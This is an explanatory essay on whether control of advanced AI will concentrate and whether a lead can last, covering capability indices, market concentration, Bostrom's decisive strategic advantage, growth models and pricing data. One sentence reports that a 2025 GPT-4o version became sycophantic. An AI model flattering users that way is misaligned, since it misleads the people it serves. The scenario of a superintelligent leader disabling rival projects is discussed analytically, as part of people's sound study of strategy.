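# Whether Control of Advanced AI and Robotics Will Concentrate, and Whether a Lead Can Last

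## What concentration and a lasting lead mean

A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Economists, security analysts and AI researchers disagree about whether control of these systems, and of the robots they may come to operate, will stay in so few hands. They also disagree about whether the leading company or country can keep its lead while rivals copy its work. These are separate questions. Evidence of short leads does not show that power will spread, because a lead can vanish in months while control stays with the same two or three actors.

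Concentration depends on how many actors control something at one time and how unequal their shares are. Persistence means that the same actor is still ahead later. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time. A first mover is the company or country that reaches a capability first, and a fast follower is a rival that reaches it soon after, often more cheaply, by learning from the first mover.

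Four hypothetical cases show how concentration and a lasting lead can combine. In the first, a single company pulls ahead and no rival ever catches up, so control is concentrated and the lead lasts. In the second, three companies, each with tens of billions of dollars of equipment, match one another's advances within months. No lead lasts, but control is still concentrated because anyone who wants the best system has only three sellers to choose from. In the third, hundreds of firms, universities and states can copy advances just as quickly, so there is neither a lasting lead nor concentration. In the fourth, one country might stay ahead for ten years while its margin shrinks a little each year. Whether that counts as a lasting lead depends on what the country does in those years. It could, for example, establish technical standards or a military balance that outlast the margin.

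The last two years look most like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic taking turns in the lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an aggregate score of model capability called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models (systems that work through intermediate steps before they answer) set a new record on the index. OpenAI made ten of them, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. First place changed hands five times, and Google's two turns lasted sixteen and twenty-three days. At least one of these changes is uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with 162.5 against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a gap smaller than the uncertainty of about three points either way on each score.

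The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also reports that rivals have repeatedly contested the technical lead in models and that prices have fallen, while a few firms hold much of the computing power, data and skills that go into the models.

### How developers make, run and copy a model

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers. Each number, called a weight or parameter, sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train a model in stages. They first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised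 chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples from a particular field or by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Post-training needs less computing and more human labour. As of early 2026, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference means running the finished model, passing a user's request through the weights to get an answer. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from these better methods.

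A trained AI model is a file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it was then by far the largest open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Another copy costs almost nothing to make and leaves the original intact.

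*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes chips from data, algorithms and trained models because a chip in use by one user is unavailable to anyone else, and its owner can exclude others. A large data centre costs up to several billion dollars, and a company that knows how to build one must still pay for the next one. Chip factories are no easier to duplicate, since each needs its own building, machines and trained staff.

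Only someone who has the file can copy a model so cheaply. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) notes that American frontier developers have largely kept their models proprietary. They sell access instead, so a rival has to imitate the models, for instance by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rival still has to pay for its own chips and staff. Even someone who has a copy may not have enough chips to serve many users. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, whereas a model in high demand needs thousands. A well-equipped university could download Kimi K3 and run it for its own laboratories, but it would need data centres to offer it to a hundred million people.

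### What there is to control

Control of AI can therefore mean control of several different things. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the industry into five layers. The bottom layer is compute, meaning processors and fast memory chips. The next is infrastructure, meaning data centres and the cloud services that rent them out. Above that are data and the tools for handling it, then the models, and finally the applications people use, such as chatbots. Robots use all five layers and also need a body with motors, gears, sensors and a battery, as well as the factories and parts makers that produce it. The software that steers a robot can be copied like any other model, but each additional robot needs its own body.

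A layer is open when many firms can do the work in it, and closed when the work takes equipment or know-how that few have. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard tool of competition authorities. The index is calculated by squaring each firm's share of the market, adding up the squares and multiplying by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu finds about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms, and 1,410 for cloud services, or about seven. The scores rise steeply from there, reaching 10,000 for the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, which only one company makes.

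There is some reason to doubt the low score for models. It is based on traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace where Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July 2026. Purchases made directly from OpenAI or Google don't appear in the data, and Akimitsu warns that the data are not a census. Counting developers by the models they release gives an even lower score, but Akimitsu's count includes 164 "frontier" models for 2025 alone. That is a far broader group than the top models, where three companies have taken turns in the lead, so how open the model layer is depends on how good a model the buyer needs.

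Counting by country changes the answer again. Chinese organisations released 79 of those 164 models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone bring the country index to about 4,000. So although many firms release models in this layer, most of the models come from two countries.

Firms in an open layer may have less freedom than the score suggests, because they all buy from a closed one. The sole supplier of an input can refuse to sell it, which Akimitsu argues is a bigger threat than a high price. If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, a 10% rise in its price adds only 0.1% to that cost. Gallium, a metal that some chips need, makes up a negligible share of their cost, so even a large price rise barely matters to a chipmaker. But without gallium, the chipmaker cannot make those chips at all, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply.

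The same company can also work in several layers at once. Frost and colleagues find that the large listed American AI companies worked in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual because they are at the frontier in models but sell few chips or cloud services. They are building up capacity through partnerships and investment deals.

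### Months ahead and points ahead

The lead in time is how many months earlier the leader reached the level the follower has now. The capability gap is how much more able the leader's system is today, on some stated scale. For example, Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level on 5 March, with 158.6, so the lead in time was a little over four months. By July the highest score was Claude Fable 5's 162.5, so the capability gap was about 5 points. Epoch AI compares an 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

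A follower that stays the same number of months behind could still fall further behind in what its systems can do if the frontier speeds up. Record scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. A four-month lag is therefore a gap of nearly 5 points at the faster pace, compared with 2 at the slower one.

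The measured gap also depends on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and puts GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind the closed models. On Epoch AI's scores, the same model trails by about seven months, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro already scored higher in November 2025.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) separates two kinds of performance measure. On some, outspending everyone brings only a temporary advantage, because better hardware and methods soon let poorer developers catch up. On others, more performance is always worth having, and whoever can keep paying for compute can keep capabilities that smaller players lack. Once a model fills in a tax return correctly, for example, a better model adds little. Breaking into computer networks is closer to a contest, because the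 attacker's speed counts against defenders who are also improving, so an edge keeps its value however good both sides become.

### Who is ahead in late 2026

Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models in the United States. China has dozens of developers, among them Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Newcomers can still enter the field. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that was among the three most used on OpenRouter by the end of the month, though a heavily used model is not necessarily the best. On Arena, where people vote blind between models, Google held the top three places in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary. Meta was fourth, Anthropic seventh, and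 the highest Chinese entry, Kimi K3, 22nd. Those votes reflect users' taste, so the exact order means little. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world bipolar and attributes about 75% of the world's AI computing-cluster performance as of May 2025 to the United States and 15% to China.

### Four views of what comes next

Some people expect a lead to grow until rivals cannot catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the reasoning that once AI systems do the AI research, even a small head start widens at an accelerating pace. Others expect a few companies to keep the field to themselves because of economies of scale. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* argues that training a model is expensive but each further use is cheap, so average cost falls as output grows. Still others disagree with both views because they believe copying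 erodes every lead, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses this argument against what it calls the "Durable Lead Assumption" in American policy. Some also put their hopes in diffusion, the spread of a technology to more makers and users. Segal writes that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hope that using AI across their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it.

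The disagreement is largely about facts. The view that copying will erode a lead requires that today's lead is short and that copies are nearly as good as the originals. People who expect a runaway lead can accept both, because their argument depends on whether AI that does AI research will speed up the leader more than the followers. The case for a few lasting giants is strongest if a lead rests on computing power, which costs money every year, and weaker if it rests on know-how, which spreads to competitors. Outsiders can make up for not inventing AI by using it widely, but only if they can still buy chips and the strongest models. For robots, every forecast depends on how fast factories can build the bodies, because only the software can be copied as easily as a file.

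## The view that a lead grows until rivals cannot catch up

If a leader and its rival improve at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them never changes. The ratio grows only if the leader improves faster, and then the gap soon becomes very large. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 4%, the ratio between them is multiplied each year by 1.30/1.04, or 1.25. The faster economy is three times the size of the other after five years, nine times after ten years, and about 87 times after twenty. People who expect a runaway lead therefore have to explain why being ahead would make the leader improve faster. Most of them point to AI systems that help to build better AI systems.

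### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to permit complete world domination. Bostrom treats the speed at which an AI improves as the effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Human researchers supply nearly all the effort at first. The AI supplies more as it becomes more able, and beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of the effort.

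If the difficulty stays constant and the AI does all the work on itself, its capability grows exponentially. A follower six months behind on the same curve would stay at the same fraction of the leader's level, so exponential growth alone would not leave it behind. Bostrom also considers a case in which improvement gets easier as the system gets better. Before the crossover, outside effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and just short of 18 months after the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. A follower six months behind on the same curve would by then have improved less than fourfold since its own crossover. The curve is only an illustration, and Bostrom concedes that nobody knows how the difficulty would really change.

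Bostrom also describes a slower case, in which an AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, far beyond human ability, and the leader starts six months before its rival. Each project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore has superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and could use that time to disable the rival project. Head starts of this size are common. In six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including the fission bomb and human spaceflight, Bostrom finds gaps of one to 60 months.

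In Bostrom's account, copying helps the follower, but he doubts that it helps more and more as the gap widens. A project that falls too far behind might not understand the leader's advances or might lack the equipment to use them, just as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. An AI that does its own research also has no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

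### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

Many people reject this picture because they don't believe in such sudden jumps. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued by analogy with historical cases that a gradual speed-up could have the same result. The value of a lead depends on how much progress happens during it. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo suggested that over the last century or so, a lead of 20 years in military technology, or perhaps 40, would have let a small country defeat a large one. If research and industry run 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead equals 50 years of progress at the normal pace.

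Kokotajlo has since conceded that the core of his 2019 argument fails to the extent that many projects share in the speed-up. A follower that also works 100 times faster needs only a hundredth of the time to cover the same ground, so the lead in months can shrink as fast as the progress made per month grows. He still thinks gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage, but the leader would need something its rivals lack. His 2025 version assumes such a gap, in which one country has superintelligent AI and nobody else does for the next few months or years.

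### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), the essay that prompted that discussion, Tom Davidson asks whether a country could reach a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country cannot now simply buy more workers with its extra output, but with AGI it could, and the new workers would produce more output to pay for still more workers. Davidson expects the growth rate to rise as a result, though he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

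He illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose one economy has an output of 100 and grows by 4% a year at first, while another has 50 and grows by 2%. After 20 years they have reached 500 and 83, so a twofold lead has become sixfold. After 24 years the lead is 26-fold. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 25, so some physical limit would have to slow it down before then.

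The calculation assumes that the two economies are isolated from each other. If countries trade, each trading bloc grows as a unit. The United States has only about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. He thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

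No country makes everything it needs, however. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that even if a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. If its output was doubling every year, the country would soon make up the loss.

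Davidson finds the diffusion of technology to other countries a harder objection to answer. AI labour is worth most in combination with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI systems would probably show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales, and Chinese companies might take the customers. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. The most likely route, in his view, is for the United States and its allies to extend today's chip export controls so that they outgrow authoritarian countries.

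A single company might find it easier to coordinate such an effort, but it would start with far less physical capital. Davidson generously assumes it has $1 trillion of factories and machines and nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns, it would have to double its stock every month, but he estimates that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI. He has since become more open to the idea that a company could succeed, because its AI could be well beyond AGI by the time it starts, but he would still bet against it.

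Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world would not necessarily dominate it. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, compares the military advantage from superintelligence only with that from nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objects, in the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, that other countries already have nuclear weapons. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot impose its will on either. One reply is that a country so far ahead would eventually find a way to destroy its rivals' weapons before they could retaliate. That may be true, but it is a prediction about weapons that the growth equation does not support. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly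 questions the claims of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In January 2025, Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes the claim more firmly, stating that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". It argues that a developer with more computing power can run more experiments and so find more improvements in method, which make its computing power go further. This feedback strengthens as AI does more of the research.

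The paper estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that the right policies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. At the recent rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index, that lead would equal 14 to 28 points.

In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking machines, disrupted distillation by Chinese companies and promoted American AI abroad. Its lead over China is 12 to 24 months and growing. The few companies at the frontier are all American, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. In the second, the United States leaves loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China is faster than the United States to use AI in its economy and armed forces, which shifts the balance of power in its favour. Huawei and Alibaba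 win customers in poorer countries with cheaper models that are good enough.

In the second scenario, China keeps up for two more years despite producing far less computing power at home, because its developers use foreign data centres, smuggled chips and the outputs of American models. This fits poorly with the idea that a lead grows by itself. Anthropic's argument is really that a lead compounds if governments cut the follower off from these sources. This argument is also more modest than Bostrom's, since Anthropic describes an ongoing contest without a finish line, and a two-year lead falls short of world domination.

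Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. It sells access to closed models, and the measures it wants would limit its Chinese competitors' supply of chips, make its products harder to imitate and help American companies sell abroad. It also says it fears that the Chinese government would use the strongest AI for repression, and that a close race would push companies on both sides to skip safety work. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company was urging tighter export controls again in July. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of holding unquestioned beliefs and ignoring contrary evidence. The commercial interest is a reason to want more support for the figure of 12 to 24 months, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic offers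 the figure as a judgement and doesn't calculate what each measure would add.

### Whether a leader can keep its advances to itself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a small group could stay ahead of the world. In a guest passage in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he writes that new technologies usually spread, because they are worth more to their owners when more people use them. He argues that a small group with a better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology makes up for the difference in size. He calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. In a 2019 reply to Kokotajlo, he added that a project which refuses to sell its inventions earns less and so falls behind in computing power.

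Kokotajlo answered that the leader can buy everyone else's products while keeping its own methods secret. One company can guard a secret more easily than the rest of the economy can, and investors or a government could pay its bills for several years. Both could be right, over different periods. A leader whose advantage becomes decisive within a year can rely on investors' money until then, but one that needs twenty years has to sell its products. Today's leaders do sell theirs, which pays for their next models but also lets competitors use the current ones. Anthropic counts revenue among the advantages that American companies have over Chinese ones.

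In his 2025 exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that copying would be too slow to matter, because by the time human engineers had taken apart a new product and understood it, the leader would have moved on. Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention but not copying, since a copier starts with more clues. They then realized that Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superintelligence facing human engineers, while Davidson was imagining followers that also had powerful AI. Davidson accepted that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month gap might be like having a thousand times more researchers, each thinking four times faster. German companies using Chinese AI could then be too slow to catch up. But if two American companies were competing for customers, German companies could buy the better AI instead.

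Parker Whitfill, an economics researcher, takes this point about access further. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. It would be ahead, and would have spent far less because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. If this is right, using each model to build the next helps whoever can use the latest model, even if another company built it.

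Whitfill's argument requires that a follower can use GPT-8 for AI research about as freely as OpenAI can, and that it has enough chips to run GPT-8 and train its successor. Bostrom and Kokotajlo assume that followers have almost no such access when it matters most. Anthropic's position is in between. Its paper lists the use of American models for AI research among the ways Chinese developers keep up, which supports Whitfill, but Anthropic also asks the government to help stop that use.

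A company might forbid customers to use its model to build a competitor, but Whitfill doubts that it could enforce the ban legally or technically. A more promising approach is to keep its best model for its own researchers and sell weaker or more specialised ones. It could also limit how much work outsiders can get from the best model, since research by AI may take a great deal of computing. Neither method helps if someone steals the best model's weights.

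Delaying the release of models also limits the lead that the delay protects. If the company releases each model six months after its own researchers start using it, a follower with enough chips can start from a model that is six months old. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, six months amounts to a gap of 7 points. On Bostrom's steepest curve, the leading system could have improved a thousandfold when one six months behind has improved fourfold.

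## The view that high costs leave AI to a few companies

If only a few companies could afford to build the best models, they could control the frontier for decades, even if none of them ever pulled away from the others. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain why this might happen in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of the 2023 paper that made the argument from average cost.

A developer pays a large sum once to pre-train a model, a smaller sum to adapt it to each field, and a little more each time somebody uses it. Epoch AI put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million, and spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. Developers pay most of their costs before they have any customers, which gives large developers economies of scale. The same model can also check computer code, plan a holiday and edit a letter, so a company that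 has paid for pre-training can enter another line of business cheaply. Savings from making several products with the same equipment or knowledge are called economies of scope.

A second company struggles because it must pay the full cost of training a model but has fewer users to spread it over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $1 billion to train and $20 a year to serve each user, and that 100 million people want the service. A company that serves all of them spends $3 billion, or $30 per user. A newcomer that wins 10 million of them spends $120 per user, so it loses money if it charges anything close to $30. If the two companies split the market evenly, each spends $40 per user, and together they spend $4 billion instead of $3 billion. This market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it at a lower total cost than several could.

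Price competition makes things worse for the newcomer. Once both companies have trained their models, neither can get the training money back by leaving the market, and either one gains by taking a customer at any price above $20. They could undercut each other until neither recovers the billion dollars it spent on training. A newcomer that foresees this may decide not to enter.

The number of companies the market can support depends on the cost of training relative to the size of the market. With a billion users instead of 100 million, one company would spend $21 per user and two equal companies would each spend $22, so there would be room for a second. If the cost of training then rose to $10 billion, the figures would return to $30 and $40. Korinek and Vipra expect both training costs and the market to grow but don't know which will grow faster. If training costs grow faster, the market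 will support fewer companies.

### Data, staff and suppliers

Newcomers need training data as well as computing power. Korinek and Vipra warn that developers will soon run out of good public text, which favours companies such as Google and Meta that hold large private collections. Many publishers have also blocked the programs that gather text for training. By one count, 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's programs. Developers can use models to generate training data instead, but that takes more computing power.

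Skilled staff are scarce too. Researchers prefer to work at places with plenty of computing power and other good researchers, so a newcomer often has to pay extra to hire people away from the leading companies.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, measured how concentrated AI workers are in a few firms. They searched the job titles and descriptions in about 535 million employment records from 58 countries for key terms to identify AI jobs. They then counted moves from those jobs to other firms between 2010 and 2022, within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of firms that hired the most people received 73.0% of the moves in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. Past hiring also gave firms a slightly more than proportional advantage in later hiring. The study estimates that in the United States,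 a firm with twice as many past hires as another would attract about 2.06 times as many new ones.

The American AI network alone had 2,255 firms in 2022, so its top tenth was about 225 firms. Its ten most central members included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. Hiring outside AI was more concentrated, with about 83% of moves going to the top tenth. The leading AI employers also changed more often, with 72.6% of the firms at the core of the American AI network staying there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs. The data stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so they miss the bidding for researchers since then. They support the claim that AI hiring was concentrating, but they can't show whether three or four developers now employ most of the people who know how to train a frontier model.

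Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, in which a model developer combines with its suppliers or with the companies that reach its customers. A cloud company that builds its own models could squeeze a rival developer that rents its computers. Their example was Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI still depended heavily on Microsoft in 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on press reports of OpenAI's accounts, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft. On the customer side, Google and Microsoft can put AI into office software that people already use. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that integration can also benefit customers, because a combined company adds one profit margin where two separate companies would add two.

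### The legal argument and its critics

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning may be a natural monopoly. The formal test is whether one firm can produce the total output at a lower cost than two firms that split it. Narechania thought AI was likely to pass because each additional query lowers the training cost per query. He also argued that the company with the first product on the market can collect data from users before any competitor, and that using this data to improve the product attracts more users. He and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed remedies that include regulating AI companies like utilities and creating a public alternative.

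In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review's online edition, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that training is cheap compared with the market it opens up. They use a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5, along with about $5 billion a year for running ChatGPT and more than $13 billion for OpenAI's 2025 revenue. On those numbers, the revenue left after paying to run ChatGPT would have covered the cost of training GPT-5 eight times.

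The reported accounts look much worse. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, an operating loss of nearly $21 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mainly to spending on research, development and growth. That is probably right, but a company has to keep doing research to stay at the frontier, so a newcomer would have to pay for much more than one training run. Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's October filing to sell shares to the public.

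Running costs are also large, which weakens the case for a natural monopoly. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was 1.72 times that amount. Some of that spending went to training and research, but a company that has to add chips whenever it adds customers gains less from size than one that sells ordinary software.

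Goldstein and Salib are more convincing on the cost of matching an existing model. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. They compare this to a railway business in which the price of laying track halves every eight months, so the first company's expensive line gives it little protection. But if spending at the frontier keeps tripling every year, the best model in two years will cost about $9 billion, so entering the market at the frontier would become more expensive even as entering just behind it became cheaper.

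The outcome therefore depends largely on what customers will accept. If they're happy with a model that was the best six months ago, a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that cheaper models can't yet do. Goldstein and Salib think this is already the case, and they would leave the industry unregulated for now. They see a short period of high profits as a useful reward for advancing the frontier.

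Even if they are right about prices, control could stay concentrated. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition keeps their profit margins at around 1%, as in American grocery shops, so they can't overcharge anyone. But their systems do about 6% of all the work in the economy, and Goldstein and Salib describe the companies as immensely powerful.

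### Prices and market shares

Korinek and Vipra themselves described fierce competition in 2024. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons, OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's, and many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which companies with interchangeable products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit.

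Prices have kept falling since, though not for every kind of model. Developers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price halves every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Prices for flagship models show no clear decline, because models that reason before they answer cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. Some of this premium may come from market power and some from the cost of running a bigger system, but list prices don't show how much comes from each.

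Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses payments recorded by Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software to American businesses. His November update reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a single month. Yet the expensive flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

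The market leader has changed, but the market hasn't become less concentrated. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives these shares of what large organisations spend on language models:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

OpenAI lost nearly half its share, and most of that loss went to two companies that were already at the frontier. These three companies alone contributed about 2,690 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. Both figures are far above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market and Akimitsu's 1,150 for OpenRouter's traffic. The shares appear to come from surveys by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so Anthropic's exact share should be treated with some caution.

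Ramp's data give an independent check, although they count paying customers instead of dollars. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was winning customers back by August. In October, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was at 6.3%, up from 4.1% a month earlier.

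Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to turn the contest into a three-way race, partly because it has so much computing power. Korinek and Vipra made a similar point earlier about Musk's xAI, whose Grok-2 was among their top three models within 17 months of the company's founding. They took this as evidence that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". Very few companies can spend that much, so SpaceXAI's growth is good evidence against a monopoly but only weak evidence that control won't stay with a handful of companies.

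### Switching and user data

Businesses rarely leave an AI provider altogether, but many pay more than one. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites figures showing that only 11% of business teams changed their model provider within a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from the same provider. Ramp found that 56.8% of its businesses paid for AI in October. The shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% paid both. At least half of the businesses that pay for AI can therefore shift work between the two companies without signing a new contract.

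Studies of purchases suggest that some customers do switch models quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that customers on the OpenRouter marketplace took up new models rapidly, that use settled within weeks, and that many applications used several models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which also used data from Microsoft's cloud service, found frequent turnover among the leading models and their makers. But it also found that most firms give the bulk of their work to one model, even though a growing share try several.

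OpenRouter's customers probably switch more easily than the average AI customer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that they are software developers who want the option to switch. A large company that has tested a model and built it into its systems switches more slowly. Even so, a newcomer can start by selling to the buyers who switch easily.

User data seems to have done little to help AI companies keep customers. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sold OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI. Two years later, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in business spending. OpenAI should have been very hard to catch if data from its users had led to better models and then to still more users.

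Korinek and Vipra doubted that user data was the main source of improvement, and Goldstein and Salib argue that it matters even less now. Developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that rewards answers a program can check. This requires well-designed problems and simulated workplaces more than records of conversations. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as happened in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic. Goldstein and Salib accept that data from people could become important again for jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

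The product built around a model may keep customers better than data does. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this preference partly to tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and partly to public tests being a poor guide to real work.

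### Why open-weight models and closed-model revenue grow together

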